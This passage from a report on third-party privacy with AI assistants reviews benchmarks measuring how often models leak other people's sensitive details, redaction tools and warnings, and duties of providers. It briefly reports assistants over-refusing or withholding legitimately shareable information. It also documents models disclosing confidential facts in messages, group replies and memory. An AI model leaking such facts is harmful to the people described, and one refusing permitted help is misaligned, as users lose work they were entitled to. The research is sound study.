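| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% | 11.5 |
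| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% | 15.2 |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% | 28.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Its ratio is close to GPT-5's, so it was hardly more selective and simply wrote less informative messages. Across the models, those that included more of the necessary items tended to leak more of the sensitive ones, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Grok-3 was an exception, leaking more than twice as much as GPT-5 while including only slightly more of what the recipient needed. So at least the worst models have room to cut leaks without making their messages less useful.

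Models also leaked more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate, and generally leaked less to people outside the company. GPT-5 leaked information in 42% of messages to colleagues of equal rank, 36% of messages to superiors and 17% of messages to outsiders. Fu and colleagues looked more closely at Grok-3 and found that it was prone to leak personal data to superiors and peers. If the manager who has Dabney's sick note asks an agent to update a director on staffing, the message would go to a superior, so a leak would be more likely than in a message to a subordinate.

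The sensitive items also included business secrets, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept, so these rates cover more than personal data. The scenarios were synthetic, and developers have since replaced most of the models. But the agents had to pick out what one recipient needed from mixed material, much as an assistant does with a pasted clinical note.

### Replying to a group

An assistant in a group chat has to consider several recipients at once. With 19 colleagues and three private facts, there are 57 combinations of fact and recipient, and one inappropriate combination is enough for a leak.

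*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 invented workplace conversations among teams of 20. The assistant speaks for one team member and has notes from that person's earlier private conversations. The notes mix a sensitive fact, such as a chronic illness, family responsibilities or immigration status, with practical preferences that follow from it. Each conversation ends with a colleague's reasonable question, such as one about scheduling or travel. A good answer would, for example, decline an early shift without mentioning the illness.

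To measure the effect of the group, the researchers sent the assistant's answer only to the colleague who had asked the question in one version of the conversations, and to everyone in the other. In both versions, they told the model that the user was uncomfortable sharing the information and whom to keep it from.

| Model | Leaks in a private reply | Leaks in a group reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
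| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison, leaked secrets in about one in seven private replies and more than one in four group replies, even though a note told it whom to keep them from. A pasted document usually comes with no such note. The secrets also belonged to the person the assistant was speaking for, whom it has the most obvious reason to protect. *MuPPET* does not measure how often a model would reveal somebody else's illness mentioned in the notes, but there is little reason to expect it to be more careful with other people's information.

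The small models leaked in more than half of their group replies. This matters to people who run a model on their own computer to keep a record away from AI companies, since most personal computers can only run a small one. Accepting the risk of leaks to keep the record from those companies may be reasonable for the receptionist's referral letter, which a person reads before sending, but it would be a bad choice for an agent that posts to a group by itself.

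### Combining what the user said in different chats

Assistants can also reveal secrets through memory. *CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark, gave models invented user profiles and a series of tasks. According to Hussain and colleagues, it found that models with memory often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately. Those details were already in the profiles, but *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied secrets that nobody had stated in any one chat.

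In one of their examples, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the program code for booking it in another. In a later session, the user comes across a public directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling program at a particular clinic. No single session reveals that the user is in counselling, but together they do. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might mention the counselling, although the task doesn't require it.

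Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 288 such cases, called MemJoin, and used it to test six memory systems, which select what to store from each session and what to retrieve later. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two of the answers connected the right person to the sensitive service, the place and the date.

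| What the model received | Cases with a full disclosure |
|---|---|
| No history | 0% |
| Memories retrieved by LangMem (lowest of the six) | 5.9% |
| Memories retrieved by A-Mem (highest of the six) | 13.9% |
| The full text of every session | 22.9% |

LangMem's rate was probably low more because it often failed to pass on the sensitive facts than because the model was discreet. The facts reached the model in only 60% of LangMem's trials, compared with 100% of A-Mem's. When they did, the model made the full disclosure about equally often with either system, at 13.8% and 14.4%. The rate was highest when the model received the full text of every session, much as it would if a user pasted one document after another into a single long chat.

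Memory made the answers more useful. On a scale from 0 to 3, judges gave them an average of 0.94 without any history and between 1.68 and 1.82 with the six memory systems. But the disclosures were mostly unnecessary, since at least nine in ten of the answers that completed a task contained none. The model completed at most 20% of tasks with any of the six systems, so a more capable model could behave quite differently.

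In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed the clues that connected the sessions, such as shared codes, but left the sensitive facts in place. Removing the clues could change whether the model stated the secret, so checking each stored memory for sensitive words would not be enough. Suppose Dabney pastes a letter saying her husband has an appointment at "the Thursday clinic", and later pastes a hospital leaflet that describes the Thursday clinic as an HIV service. Each text could pass such a check, but the assistant could still connect them when she asks for help with a note to his employer.

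### Larger models and other remedies

Benchmark results are mixed on whether larger models protect privacy better. In *IDP-Bench*, larger models were better at judging whether sharing was appropriate. In *MuPPET*, the two commercial models leaked far less than the small open-weight ones. But leakage showed no steady trend with size within the Qwen3 family, where the 4B model leaked less to groups than the 8B and 14B models. Fu and colleagues found that neither greater size nor more reasoning solved the problem in office tasks, and that larger models sometimes leaked more.

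Part of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark measures. A larger model is better at answering direct questions about privacy. In an office task, nobody asks about privacy, so the model has to apply its knowledge of privacy norms unprompted while doing something else. The larger model's skill at finding relevant material and writing a full message can also lead it to include more sensitive information.

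Added defences have helped only somewhat. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that existing methods for protecting privacy in group conversations reduced leaks but made replies less useful, and the models still had trouble keeping track of who should know what. Fu and colleagues found that the wording of a user's instructions could also unintentionally make agents leak more of the sensitive items and include fewer of the necessary ones.

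They conclude that developers should change what the agent receives instead of relying on a better model. For the referral letter, the clinic's software could give the assistant only the lines about Dabney's symptoms, treatment and plan, so the assistant could not repeat the husband's HIV status. This works well for standard tasks where the necessary information is predictable, but a relative who pastes a letter to ask what it means needs the assistant to read all of it.

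### Speaking up, and refusing to name someone

None of these four benchmarks tests whether an assistant volunteers a privacy warning when somebody pastes a record. Hussain and colleagues asked models directly whether sharing was appropriate, which draws attention to the issue. The other three check what the assistant discloses in its answer. An assistant could get a perfect score on all of them without telling the receptionist that the note names a patient and reveals her husband's HIV status. Such silence would be normal under OpenAI's 2025 rules, as the alumni directory example shows.

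The benchmarks also don't test how a model responds when a stranger pastes a de-identified medical note and asks for the patient's name. The closest evidence is Wen and Li's experiment with interviews, in which models usually named the person unless the prompt told them not to. Most of those models therefore did not refuse by default, whatever their developers' rules. A model might be more cautious with a medical note that mentions HIV than with those interviews, which were about people's work. But it might also treat the request as an ordinary clinical task, since staff often have good reason to ask whose record they are looking at.

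## Warnings and redaction before the text is sent

Software on the user's device can warn about personal details, or remove them, before the provider receives the text. Whether this is worth the interruption depends partly on how often people's messages contain such details.

### How often chats contain private details

The largest count comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), for which Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that users had made public through share links. They gathered the conversations from search engines and web archives in August 2025, deleted the assistants' replies, and had a language model on their own machine search the users' messages for 44 kinds of private information. The model flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. The overall rate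 is close to ChatGPT's because ChatGPT supplied 87% of the conversations.

The model rated 76% of the 9,623 privacy issues it found as low-risk, typically a single detail that would not identify anyone by itself, and 23% as high-risk or critical. Health accounted for 327 issues, about 3% of the total. Even if each of those came from a different conversation, only about one conversation in 300 contained private health information.

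The 8% is a rough estimate. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations by hand. The model had flagged 69 of the 100 that most of the experts considered risky, and 14 of the 100 that they considered harmless. The hand-checked conversations were evidently not typical, because if the model had flagged 14% of all the harmless conversations, it would have flagged more than 8% of the whole collection. The model tended to miss jobs and employers, and flagged city names too often.

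Shared chats are also an unusual sample, because people chose to publish them. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. That is probably right for medical records, since few receptionists would publish a chat containing Dabney's note. It is less certain for chats in general, because the model made errors in both directions and people may share longer or more elaborate conversations than they usually have. Length matters a good deal. Among the 2,036 conversations too long for the model to process in one piece, 20% had a privacy issue, and 60% of those issues came in the last quarter of the conversation. A single reminder when the chat opens would come far too early for most of them.

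An older study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), reports much higher figures. It sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats whose users got free access in return for sharing their data. Microsoft's Azure service detected identifiers in more than 70% of the sample overall, 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The gap between 70% and 8% is mainly because the studies counted different things. Azure marked any name or organisation, including characters in stories, while Mollaeefar and colleagues told their model to ignore public information. Free access may also have attracted people with requests they would not make from their own accounts.

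Neither study separates other people's details from the user's own. The 1,492 names in the shared chats include both users' names and other people's, and an address could be the user's or a neighbour's. Mireshghallah and colleagues had a category for quoted emails and messages, which would have been the closest measure of pasted text about others, but they dropped it because GPT-4 labelled it too inaccurately. The share of chats that expose a third party is therefore unknown.

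In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 47% said they discuss health and wellness with it (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*). Many of them were presumably asking about themselves.

Doctors are more likely to be asking about somebody else. In January 2025, 25% of 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) said they used generative AI in clinical practice, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. Of those, 35% used it to write documentation after appointments and 24% used it for referrals (9% and 6% of all respondents). Only 3% of respondents said their employer prohibited such tools, and 95% had received no professional training in them. In a survey a year earlier, one-fifth of 1,006 GPs reported using AI in clinical practice, according to *Generative artificial intelligence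 in medicine*. Both surveys used convenience samples, so the rise may not be real. The figures also don't measure how often doctors paste in patient records, because a doctor can ask for help with a referral without naming the patient, or use a tool that the practice has under contract.

### Checking the text on the user's device

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, describe a Chrome extension that checks messages before ChatGPT receives them. With Dabney's note, it would work like this:

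1. The receptionist pastes the note into the text box. A language model on the clinic's computer lists the personal details it finds, and the extension highlights them.
2. The receptionist decides what to do with each one. "Ruth Dabney" can become "[NAME1]", and the model can replace "Tarrow Falls" with something vaguer, such as "a small town". Acromegaly can stay, because the specialist needs to know about it.
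3. The extension makes these changes in the text box and keeps a list on the computer that matches each placeholder to the real value.
4. The receptionist sends the edited note, and ChatGPT writes a letter about "[NAME1]".
5. The extension puts "Ruth Dabney" back into the letter on the screen, ready to copy.

Most clinical scrubbers don't remove diagnoses, but Rescriber also looks for health information. It could therefore highlight the husband's HIV status and let the receptionist delete it. Occupation is not one of its categories, so it might well not highlight "head teacher".

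The weak point is the small model, which misses many personal details. In a test on 240 samples, Llama 3 8B, which can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory, found 63% of them, and 94% of its highlights were correct. GPT-4o found 88% with the same precision, but using it means sending the unedited text to OpenAI, so the researchers included it only as a benchmark. If those rates held for each of the seven identifiers in Dabney's note, the small model would find all seven 4% of the time and GPT-4o 41% of the time. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and small models trained on clinical notes already do better. Speed was less of a problem, with a full check taking 3.4 seconds on average on an Apple computer with an M2 chip.

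The replacement step can also miss a name that is written in different ways. In early trials, the extension replaced a person's name when the first name came first but missed it when the surname came first, followed by a comma. The researchers fixed this by having GPT-4o group different forms of the same name, but the small model was too slow and limited to do this. If the receptionist's file also contained "Dabney, Ruth", the version using the small model might leave it in.

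The assistant's own model is usually better at detecting private information than a detector on the user's computer, but its warning comes only after the text has been uploaded. A provider that wants to warn people before they send anything therefore has to accept a weaker detector or require more computing power on the user's computer.

### Letting a local model write the request

Removing details can make the answer worse. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to the original and edited versions of each message. It rated the answers about equal for emails and letters, but rated the answer to the original higher when the edited message was a table full of placeholders.

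*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models to avoid this loss. A local model reads the user's full request and writes a new one without the private details. A hosted model answers the new request, and the local model then combines that answer with the original text. For the referral letter, the new request might be for a letter to an endocrinologist about a patient with acromegaly whose headaches have returned. The local model would then add Dabney's name and history.

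The researchers tested this on 237 real requests from WildChat, with GPT-4o-mini as the hosted model. Another language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as the one ChatGPT originally gave. The last column of the table shows the average share of a request's private details that reached the hosted model.

| Method | Answers at least as good | Private details sent out |
|---|---|---|
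| Send the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Redact the private details, then send | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model writes a new request | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model answers alone | 81.5% | 0% |

The 0% for redaction follows from the test's design, because the researchers defined a private detail as anything their redaction step removed. The local model, Llama 3.1 8B, did almost as well without any help (bottom row), so the hosted model improved only about one answer in 25, and using it leaked some private details. Human raters agreed with the judge's verdicts on quality only 65% to 71% of the time, so such a small gain is uncertain. Both models are now old, and the gap between a current hosted model and one that fits on a laptop may be different.

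The local model can also rewrite a request so badly that it asks for the wrong thing. When one user wanted an email rewritten, the local model asked the hosted one about cheap ways to travel. A version of PAPILLON with a different local model, Mistral-Small, was worse at protecting private details that were not in the first person, such as those in a text for translation. Li and colleagues noticed this while reading the requests and didn't measure it, but it suggests that a tool for protecting users may miss other people's private details in the text users paste. Li and colleagues also did not test PAPILLON with real users.

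### How many warnings would be right

Most chats contain nothing to warn about, so even a good detector can produce more false warnings than true ones. Suppose that 8% of chats are risky, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 chats, it gives

80 × 0.95 = 76 true warnings

920 × 0.10 = 92 false warnings

so 76 of its 168 warnings, or 45%, are right. The share falls quickly as risky chats become rarer. The bottom row of the next table uses the rate for health information in the shared chats, about three per 1,000. The last column shows what would happen if the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless chats.

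| Risky chats per 1,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Share right | Share right with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 92 | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 99.7 | 3% | 22% |

These rates are assumptions, and probably generous ones. A hand check by Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 69% of risky messages were caught and 14% of safe ones were wrongly flagged. If 8% of messages were risky, a detector with those rates would give 55 true and 129 false warnings per 1,000 messages, so 30% of its warnings would be right. Zhou and colleagues measured 94% precision for Rescriber, but they tested it on a dataset made for privacy software, where personal details are common. Its precision would be lower in ordinary chats.

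A provider could make a larger share of warnings correct by checking only the kinds of message that often contain personal details. If the detector ran only on translation requests, and 48% of them were risky as in WildChat, it would give 456 true and 52 false warnings per 1,000 requests, so 90% of the warnings would be correct. For the same reason, it would make sense to run the check when someone pastes a long text or attaches a file, or to install it on a clinic's computers, where most pasted documents are about patients.

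A warning can also be accurate but useless, as when a detector flags the user's own phone number in a job application, where the user put it on purpose. A tool meant to protect third parties would have to identify whom each detail describes, and neither the shared-chat study nor Rescriber does that.

### What hospitals have learned from alerts

Hospitals have long experience with software that warns too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the system may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unusual dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them.

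Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless. Reviewers in the individual studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. The range for allergy alerts was 63% to 100%, so most of the allergy alerts that doctors overrode gave them little useful information. The range for drug interaction alerts was 0% to 95%, which means many of those overrides could have been serious mistakes.

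Useless alerts make people less attentive to useful ones. Alert fatigue is a decline in someone's response to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss those that could prevent harm. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. It also cites a study of two large academic medical centres, where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* discusses another explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive too much information and have too little time to deal with it. A busy receptionist could experience both cognitive overload and fatigue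 from repeated alerts.

Privacy warnings might work less well than drug alerts. A receptionist who ignores a correct privacy warning gets the letter faster and will probably never hear of any harm to Dabney, while a doctor who ignores a correct allergy alert may soon have to treat the reaction. Poly and colleagues describe hard-stop alerts, which a doctor can't simply click past, as a promising way to reduce bad overrides, but say that hospitals must use them judiciously. A hard stop in a chat window might also send the receptionist to a personal phone, where there is no check.

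### What people do when they see a warning

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for office-style tasks, such as summarising emails, sorting customer complaints and searching a housing contract. The documents contained invented personal details, many of them about other people. The students did not know the study was about privacy.

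In the first session, the students used the chatbot as normal. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One sometimes left out irrelevant parts, such as the "from" and "to" lines of emails, and one barely used the chatbot. In a session a few days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, Social Security numbers or dates of birth. It listed these details before they left the browser and offered to replace them with labels or fake values. It could also shorten an address to the state and ZIP code, or a date of birth to the year.

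Three students replaced everything the panel flagged, five replaced some of it and one replaced nothing. The tenth again made little use of the chatbot and sent the flagged details unchanged. After seeing the panel, four students also cut out details by hand before sending, more thoroughly than they had before.

The researchers had deliberately made the panel ignore health and financial details. Only one student looked for things it had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were more, but did nothing. With a note like Dabney's, a panel that flagged her name and phone number but not her husband's HIV status could leave the receptionist believing the rest was safe to send.

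Comments students made as they worked help explain their choices. The students tended to keep details the chatbot seemed to need and remove those that were easy to remove. One said they would not normally replace anything but did so because it took only a click in the panel. Another said they were more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, while a third said the opposite. The third student also turned off training and memory, then stopped using the panel to replace details, apparently because they thought the settings were enough. Earlier in the same session, this student had asked the chatbot itself to replace the names in some emails, which meant sending it the names.

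The study is too small to give reliable percentages, and computer science students are not typical users. Every student had the panel in the second session, so some of the change could come from practice or from guessing what the study was about. The panel was also unrealistically accurate, because it recognised every detail of the listed kinds in documents the researchers had prepared.

Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber with 12 ChatGPT users, all chosen because they already worried about privacy. Each used it with the small on-device model and with GPT-4o, on a prepared message and on one of their own. In attempts that produced a satisfactory answer, they removed an average of 8.0 details with GPT-4o and 4.1 with the small model, but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference, but the result makes sense because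 users can't easily see what a detector has missed. One participant who noticed a miss said the tool immediately lost all credibility.

Some people protect others' privacy without being warned. One of the 12 participants had earlier asked ChatGPT about an employee who had just had a baby, and wrote "friend" instead of "employee" because the situation seemed sensitive. But many of them were reluctant to show the researchers their most personal chats, so the messages they brought were probably less revealing than their usual ones.

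### Reminding people that the data belongs to someone else

The notices in those two studies flag personal details regardless of whose they are. In *Exploring interdependent privacy*, Franz and Benlian (2022) tested a notice about other people's data, though not in a chatbot. They showed 330 Instagram users in the European Union a screenshot of the app requesting access to their contacts, and asked them what they would do. Half saw Instagram's usual request. The others saw a version with a red warning that their contacts' phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays would be shared, and a box to tick to confirm that the contacts had agreed.

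With the usual request, 18.7% said they would allow access, compared with 7.9% with the warning, a fall of 58%. Franz and Benlian report that the warning made people 62% less likely to share, but that figure is the fall in the odds, which are the number who share divided by the number who don't.

They explain the effect by a theory in which people protect others' data in three steps: they realise that data is being transferred, recognise that it belongs to someone else, and respect that person's rights. Answers to a questionnaire fitted this sequence, but people filled it in after making their choice, so some may have adjusted their answers to match it. The tick box could also have reduced sharing without making anyone think harder about their contacts, either because it required extra effort or because it made people who shared without permission state something false.

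*Keep them out of it* offers similar evidence from a large online experiment on selling personal data, though the choice was hypothetical. People were less willing to sell their data when the sale could compromise other people's privacy. They became more willing, on average, when the researchers introduced peer effects, so a warning may be less effective in an office where everyone else pastes records freely.

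People also lose almost nothing by refusing Instagram's request, and more than 80% refused it even without the warning, but the receptionist still has a letter to write. It would be easy to tick a box confirming that Dabney and her husband had agreed to the pasting, even though answering honestly would be hard. The students' behaviour suggests that a notice would work better if it also offered a ready-to-send version of the note without the couple's details.

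## Arguments for and against a duty on the assistant

A duty on the assistant is in practice a duty on the provider, which trains the model, designs the product and decides what data to keep. The duty could range from leaving a name out of a reply to refusing to work with the note at all. Offering the receptionist a ready-to-send version of the note would take the provider some work, and no law clearly requires it, so whether the provider owes this to Dabney and her husband is a moral question.

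### People who never agreed

Dabney's husband did not choose the assistant or accept its terms, and he can't object to a paste he doesn't know about. Sella-Villa (2026), in *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, argues that most privacy laws are based on a relationship between one person and one company, and so leave out the interests of anyone else whose data the company collects. His main example is the driverless taxi, which records pedestrians, and he finds that even EU law doesn't protect them adequately. He avoids the terms "bystander privacy" and "collateral privacy" because they suggest that the collection is accidental. His point also applies to assistants, because providers invite people to upload documents and can foresee that many of those documents will describe someone else. Providers therefore don't receive the husband's diagnosis purely by chance.

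People constantly talk about each other without permission. A woman who asks a pharmacist about her husband's tablets may not check with him first, and requiring her to would cut many people off from advice. Missing consent is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to refuse help, but a better reason to limit how the information is kept and used afterwards. A pharmacist doesn't normally keep a transcript of the conversation for 18 months or use it to develop a product, as an assistant's provider might.

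### Who should act when privacy is interdependent

Biczók and Chia wrote about interdependent privacy in 2013, and *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* (2020) lists many other names for similar problems, including networked privacy and multi-party privacy. Hussain and colleagues describe two reasons one person's privacy can depend on other people. Some data is directly about several people, like the line on the husband's HIV, and some characteristics, such as genes, are correlated between people. If Dabney had an inherited form of pituitary disease, a note that never mentioned her sister would still reveal something about the sister's risk. A duty to protect everyone a reader could infer something about would stop Dabney from asking about her own illness, so a workable duty has to be mostly about people the document describes.

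The fact that one person's privacy depends on another doesn't settle who should protect it. Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019), in *Your Data Is My Data*, start with the person who shares. Their three steps of realising, recognising and respecting are the ones Franz and Benlian used to explain the Instagram results. A person can show respect by holding the data back, asking permission or removing what identifies the other person. Each step depends on the one before, and the receptionist could fail at any of them:

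- She may not realise that text typed into a box on the clinic's screen goes to another company.
- She may think of the file as the clinic's, or as Dabney's, and overlook the husband. Kamleitner and Mitchell suggest that people easily feel entitled to whatever is stored on their own devices.
- She may know all this and paste the note anyway, because it saves time and her colleagues do the same.

Kamleitner and Mitchell drew this account from cases in the media, online forums and conversation, so it explains how people fail but not how often. They doubt that people can carry the responsibility alone. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz and exposed the data of more than 71 million people, about 263 others each. Nobody would ask that many friends for permission to take a quiz. Kamleitner and Mitchell therefore prefer, where possible,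 to move the work from consumers to software and professionals acting for them.

This seems to support a duty on the assistant, but the proposed "privacy assistants" work for the user and control what other companies receive. A chatbot's provider is one of those companies. Kamleitner and Mitchell warn that protective measures may fall short when they depend on organisations with an interest in collecting data. They also suggest that if someone did not realise that data was moving, the recipient alone should take the blame. That would be harsh on a provider whose user deliberately pastes a note, but fair when an assistant fetches a letter from a connected mailbox unprompted.

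According to Hussain and colleagues' summary, *Modeling interdependent privacy threats* (Liu and Biczók, 2025) distinguishes between improper sharing, storage and processing of data about several people. The receptionist shares the data, but the provider stores it and the provider's model processes it. Interdependent privacy therefore supports a duty on the person who pastes and a separate one on the provider, so the receptionist's carelessness doesn't entitle the provider to keep the husband's diagnosis for its own purposes.

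### Checking every document

An assistant can check every document at any hour, while a tired receptionist may stop checking after the tenth referral letter. The husband will never see what the receptionist pastes, and the clinic's manager probably won't either. These are strong practical reasons to give the assistant some part in protecting him. Mireshghallah and colleagues call for nudges that help users moderate what they disclose, and Kamleitner and Mitchell suggest alerts when data may belong to someone else.

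However, a model can process every word of a note and still fail to identify the people it affects. In tests by Hussain and colleagues, models recognised shared data more reliably than they identified the other people in it. Even perfect detection would not reveal whether the husband had agreed. The assistant can help with the first two of Kamleitner and Mitchell's steps by pointing out that the text is about to leave the computer and that it describes a second person. The third step often depends on facts that only the people involved know.

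Researchers have also tested few remedies. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. It identified 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a remedy for 32 of them and only proposed one for another 70, leaving 16 with neither. People in the husband's position, described in the user's material but not otherwise involved, accounted for only eight of the 123 roles recorded in the review. A provider that accepted a duty towards them would have little evidence on how to fulfil it.

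### Users with good reasons, and employers with duties

Most people who paste a document about somebody else probably have an ordinary and useful purpose. They also know things the assistant doesn't. For example, a daughter who pastes her mother's letter knows whether her mother gave it to her and asked what it meant. OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text relies on this kind of trust in users. Assistants can also be too cautious. Chen and colleagues report that assistants sometimes withheld information they could legitimately have shared, and that instructions to protect a user's secrets from other people could make them refuse too often.

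But a good reason for the task doesn't justify sharing every detail. The receptionist needs a referral letter, but that doesn't mean an AI company needs to know that the husband has HIV. Kamleitner and Mitchell criticise policymakers for assuming that anyone who holds data has the right to pass it on. Trust in the user is a reason to help without interrogating them, although it has little bearing on how long the provider should keep the text or whether it should train on it.

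Another argument against a duty on the assistant is that doctors and employers already have duties that regulators can enforce. The Australian and Dutch regulators discussed earlier held organisations responsible for what their staff pasted. A clinic that relied on the assistant to catch mistakes might also spend less on training. Kamleitner and Mitchell make the related point that when many parties share responsibility, each may have less motivation to act.

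This argument works well for Dr. Pruett but much less well for the daughter, who has no employer to train her. Even an employer may not know what its staff type, as the investigation in Victoria showed. A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The clinic would choose the tool and train its staff, and the provider would manage storage, memory and what the model repeats.

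### Warnings to people who need help

If the daughter pastes her mother's biopsy result and the answer begins with a paragraph about other people's medical privacy, the warning delays the explanation she came for. She has done nothing unusual, yet the warning could make her feel accused or put her off asking next time. Kamleitner and Mitchell's sample warning ends with the question "Do you have all necessary distribution rights?", which would be a strange thing to ask someone whose mother may have cancer. In OpenAI's alumni directory example, the model similarly avoids needless comment by adding no remark about privacy.

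There seems to be no study of how carers react to such warnings, so it is hard to say how much harm they would do. A warning can also tell the daughter about a choice without commenting on her conduct. For example, before she sends anything, the text box could offer to keep the letter out of training and delete it after the chat. Better still, the provider could make that the default for medical letters, so she would need no warning about training. The objection is therefore much stronger against moralising replies than against these quieter protections.

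### False assurance

A privacy check that finds nothing can make people less careful. The WildChat conversations studied by Mireshghallah and colleagues had been automatically scrubbed once before release, yet Azure's detector still flagged identifiers in most of the sample. Nearly 15% of the conversations also touched on sensitive topics that identifier detectors are not designed to find. In one email about a business deal, the detector flagged first names but missed the terms one of the people had agreed to.

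Jiang and colleagues similarly criticize Safe Harbor, arguing that policy has come to accept a method, removing 18 kinds of identifier, as a substitute for the goal of anonymity. If an assistant told the receptionist that the Safe Harbor version of Dabney's note contained "no personal information", she might paste it somewhere she would never have pasted the original.

A provider can avoid part of this problem by never declaring a text safe. The check could list what it found and mention that a job or a rare illness may still identify someone. But people also take the absence of a warning as reassurance, and several students in the privacy-panel study did nothing even when they noticed or suspected that the panel had missed something. An imperfect check probably still helps someone who would otherwise paste everything, but it may harm a careful person who would have edited the note by hand.

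### A translator, a medical secretary and a photocopier

People have long given private papers to others to translate, type or copy. Professional rules mostly require these workers to keep the papers confidential, without requiring them to question the client's reasons.

Translators are the closest comparison for many requests. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2022) commits members to protect and not divulge confidential information they obtain through their work. This duty isn't limited to information about the client, so it would cover Dabney's husband. None of the code's seven duties requires translators to check whether the client had permission to share the text. The association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020), written for an earlier version, extends confidentiality to the fact that a translation took place and advises against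 cleaning up objectionable language. A translator who received Dabney's note would therefore translate the line about HIV and tell nobody about it.

Hospital interpreters follow more specific rules. Under the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), they keep information within the treating team. A draft revision, NCIHC's *3. Confidentiality*, narrows this to team members who need to know. Interpreters would also consider whether they can completely erase their notes at the end of the session. An ordinary consumer chatbot couldn't meet that standard, because its log outlasts the conversation. Because a model, unlike a human translator, can't face an ethics complaint, the provider has to answer for it.

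NCIHC bases the duty on trust, because patients who trust that others will protect their privacy are more likely to disclose embarrassing facts that a doctor needs. The provider therefore has a reason for discretion even if no stranger ever identifies anyone. If Dabney expected her notes to end up in a chatbot's logs, she might not mention her husband's HIV to Dr. Pruett, who would then have less reason to offer her a test.

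A medical secretary's duty of confidence comes with the job. NHS England's *Confidentiality Policy* (2019) says the duty legally binds all employees in England's health service. It has exceptions, which in NHS England's current policy include disclosure under a court order. A secretary typing Dabney's letter works for the organisation that already holds the record, and can ask Dr. Pruett whether he meant to include the husband's diagnosis. An AI tool approved by the hospital is in a fairly similar position. Using a doctor's personal ChatGPT account is more like sending the letter to a typist at an outside firm that keeps a copy and may use it for training.

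A photocopier has no duty of confidentiality, and whoever uses it has to protect the pages. HHS applied this principle to Affinity Health Plan, which returned leased copiers without erasing their hard drives, disclosing the health information of up to 344,579 people. Affinity agreed to pay $1,215,780 to settle potential HIPAA violations. The case supports keeping the duty on the organisation using the tool. But Affinity could have erased the drives before returning them, whereas the receptionist can only ask the assistant's provider to delete its copy. A photocopier also can't recognise sensitive information, so nobody could expect it to leave any out.

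The comparisons with humans support a duty of discretion much more strongly than a duty to question the user. They also imply duties for the provider, especially to erase the text, that the model cannot fulfil through its replies alone.

### From silent help to refusal

An assistant that receives a document about somebody else could respond in five ways, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. **Help silently.** The assistant does the task and treats the document like any other.
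2. **Help with less.** It does the task but doesn't repeat identifiers the answer doesn't need, save them to memory or send them to a search engine.
3. **Add one sentence.** It does the task and mentions a specific risk or a better option, such as the clinic's own tool.
4. **Ask first.** It asks who will receive the answer, or what it is for, before doing the task.
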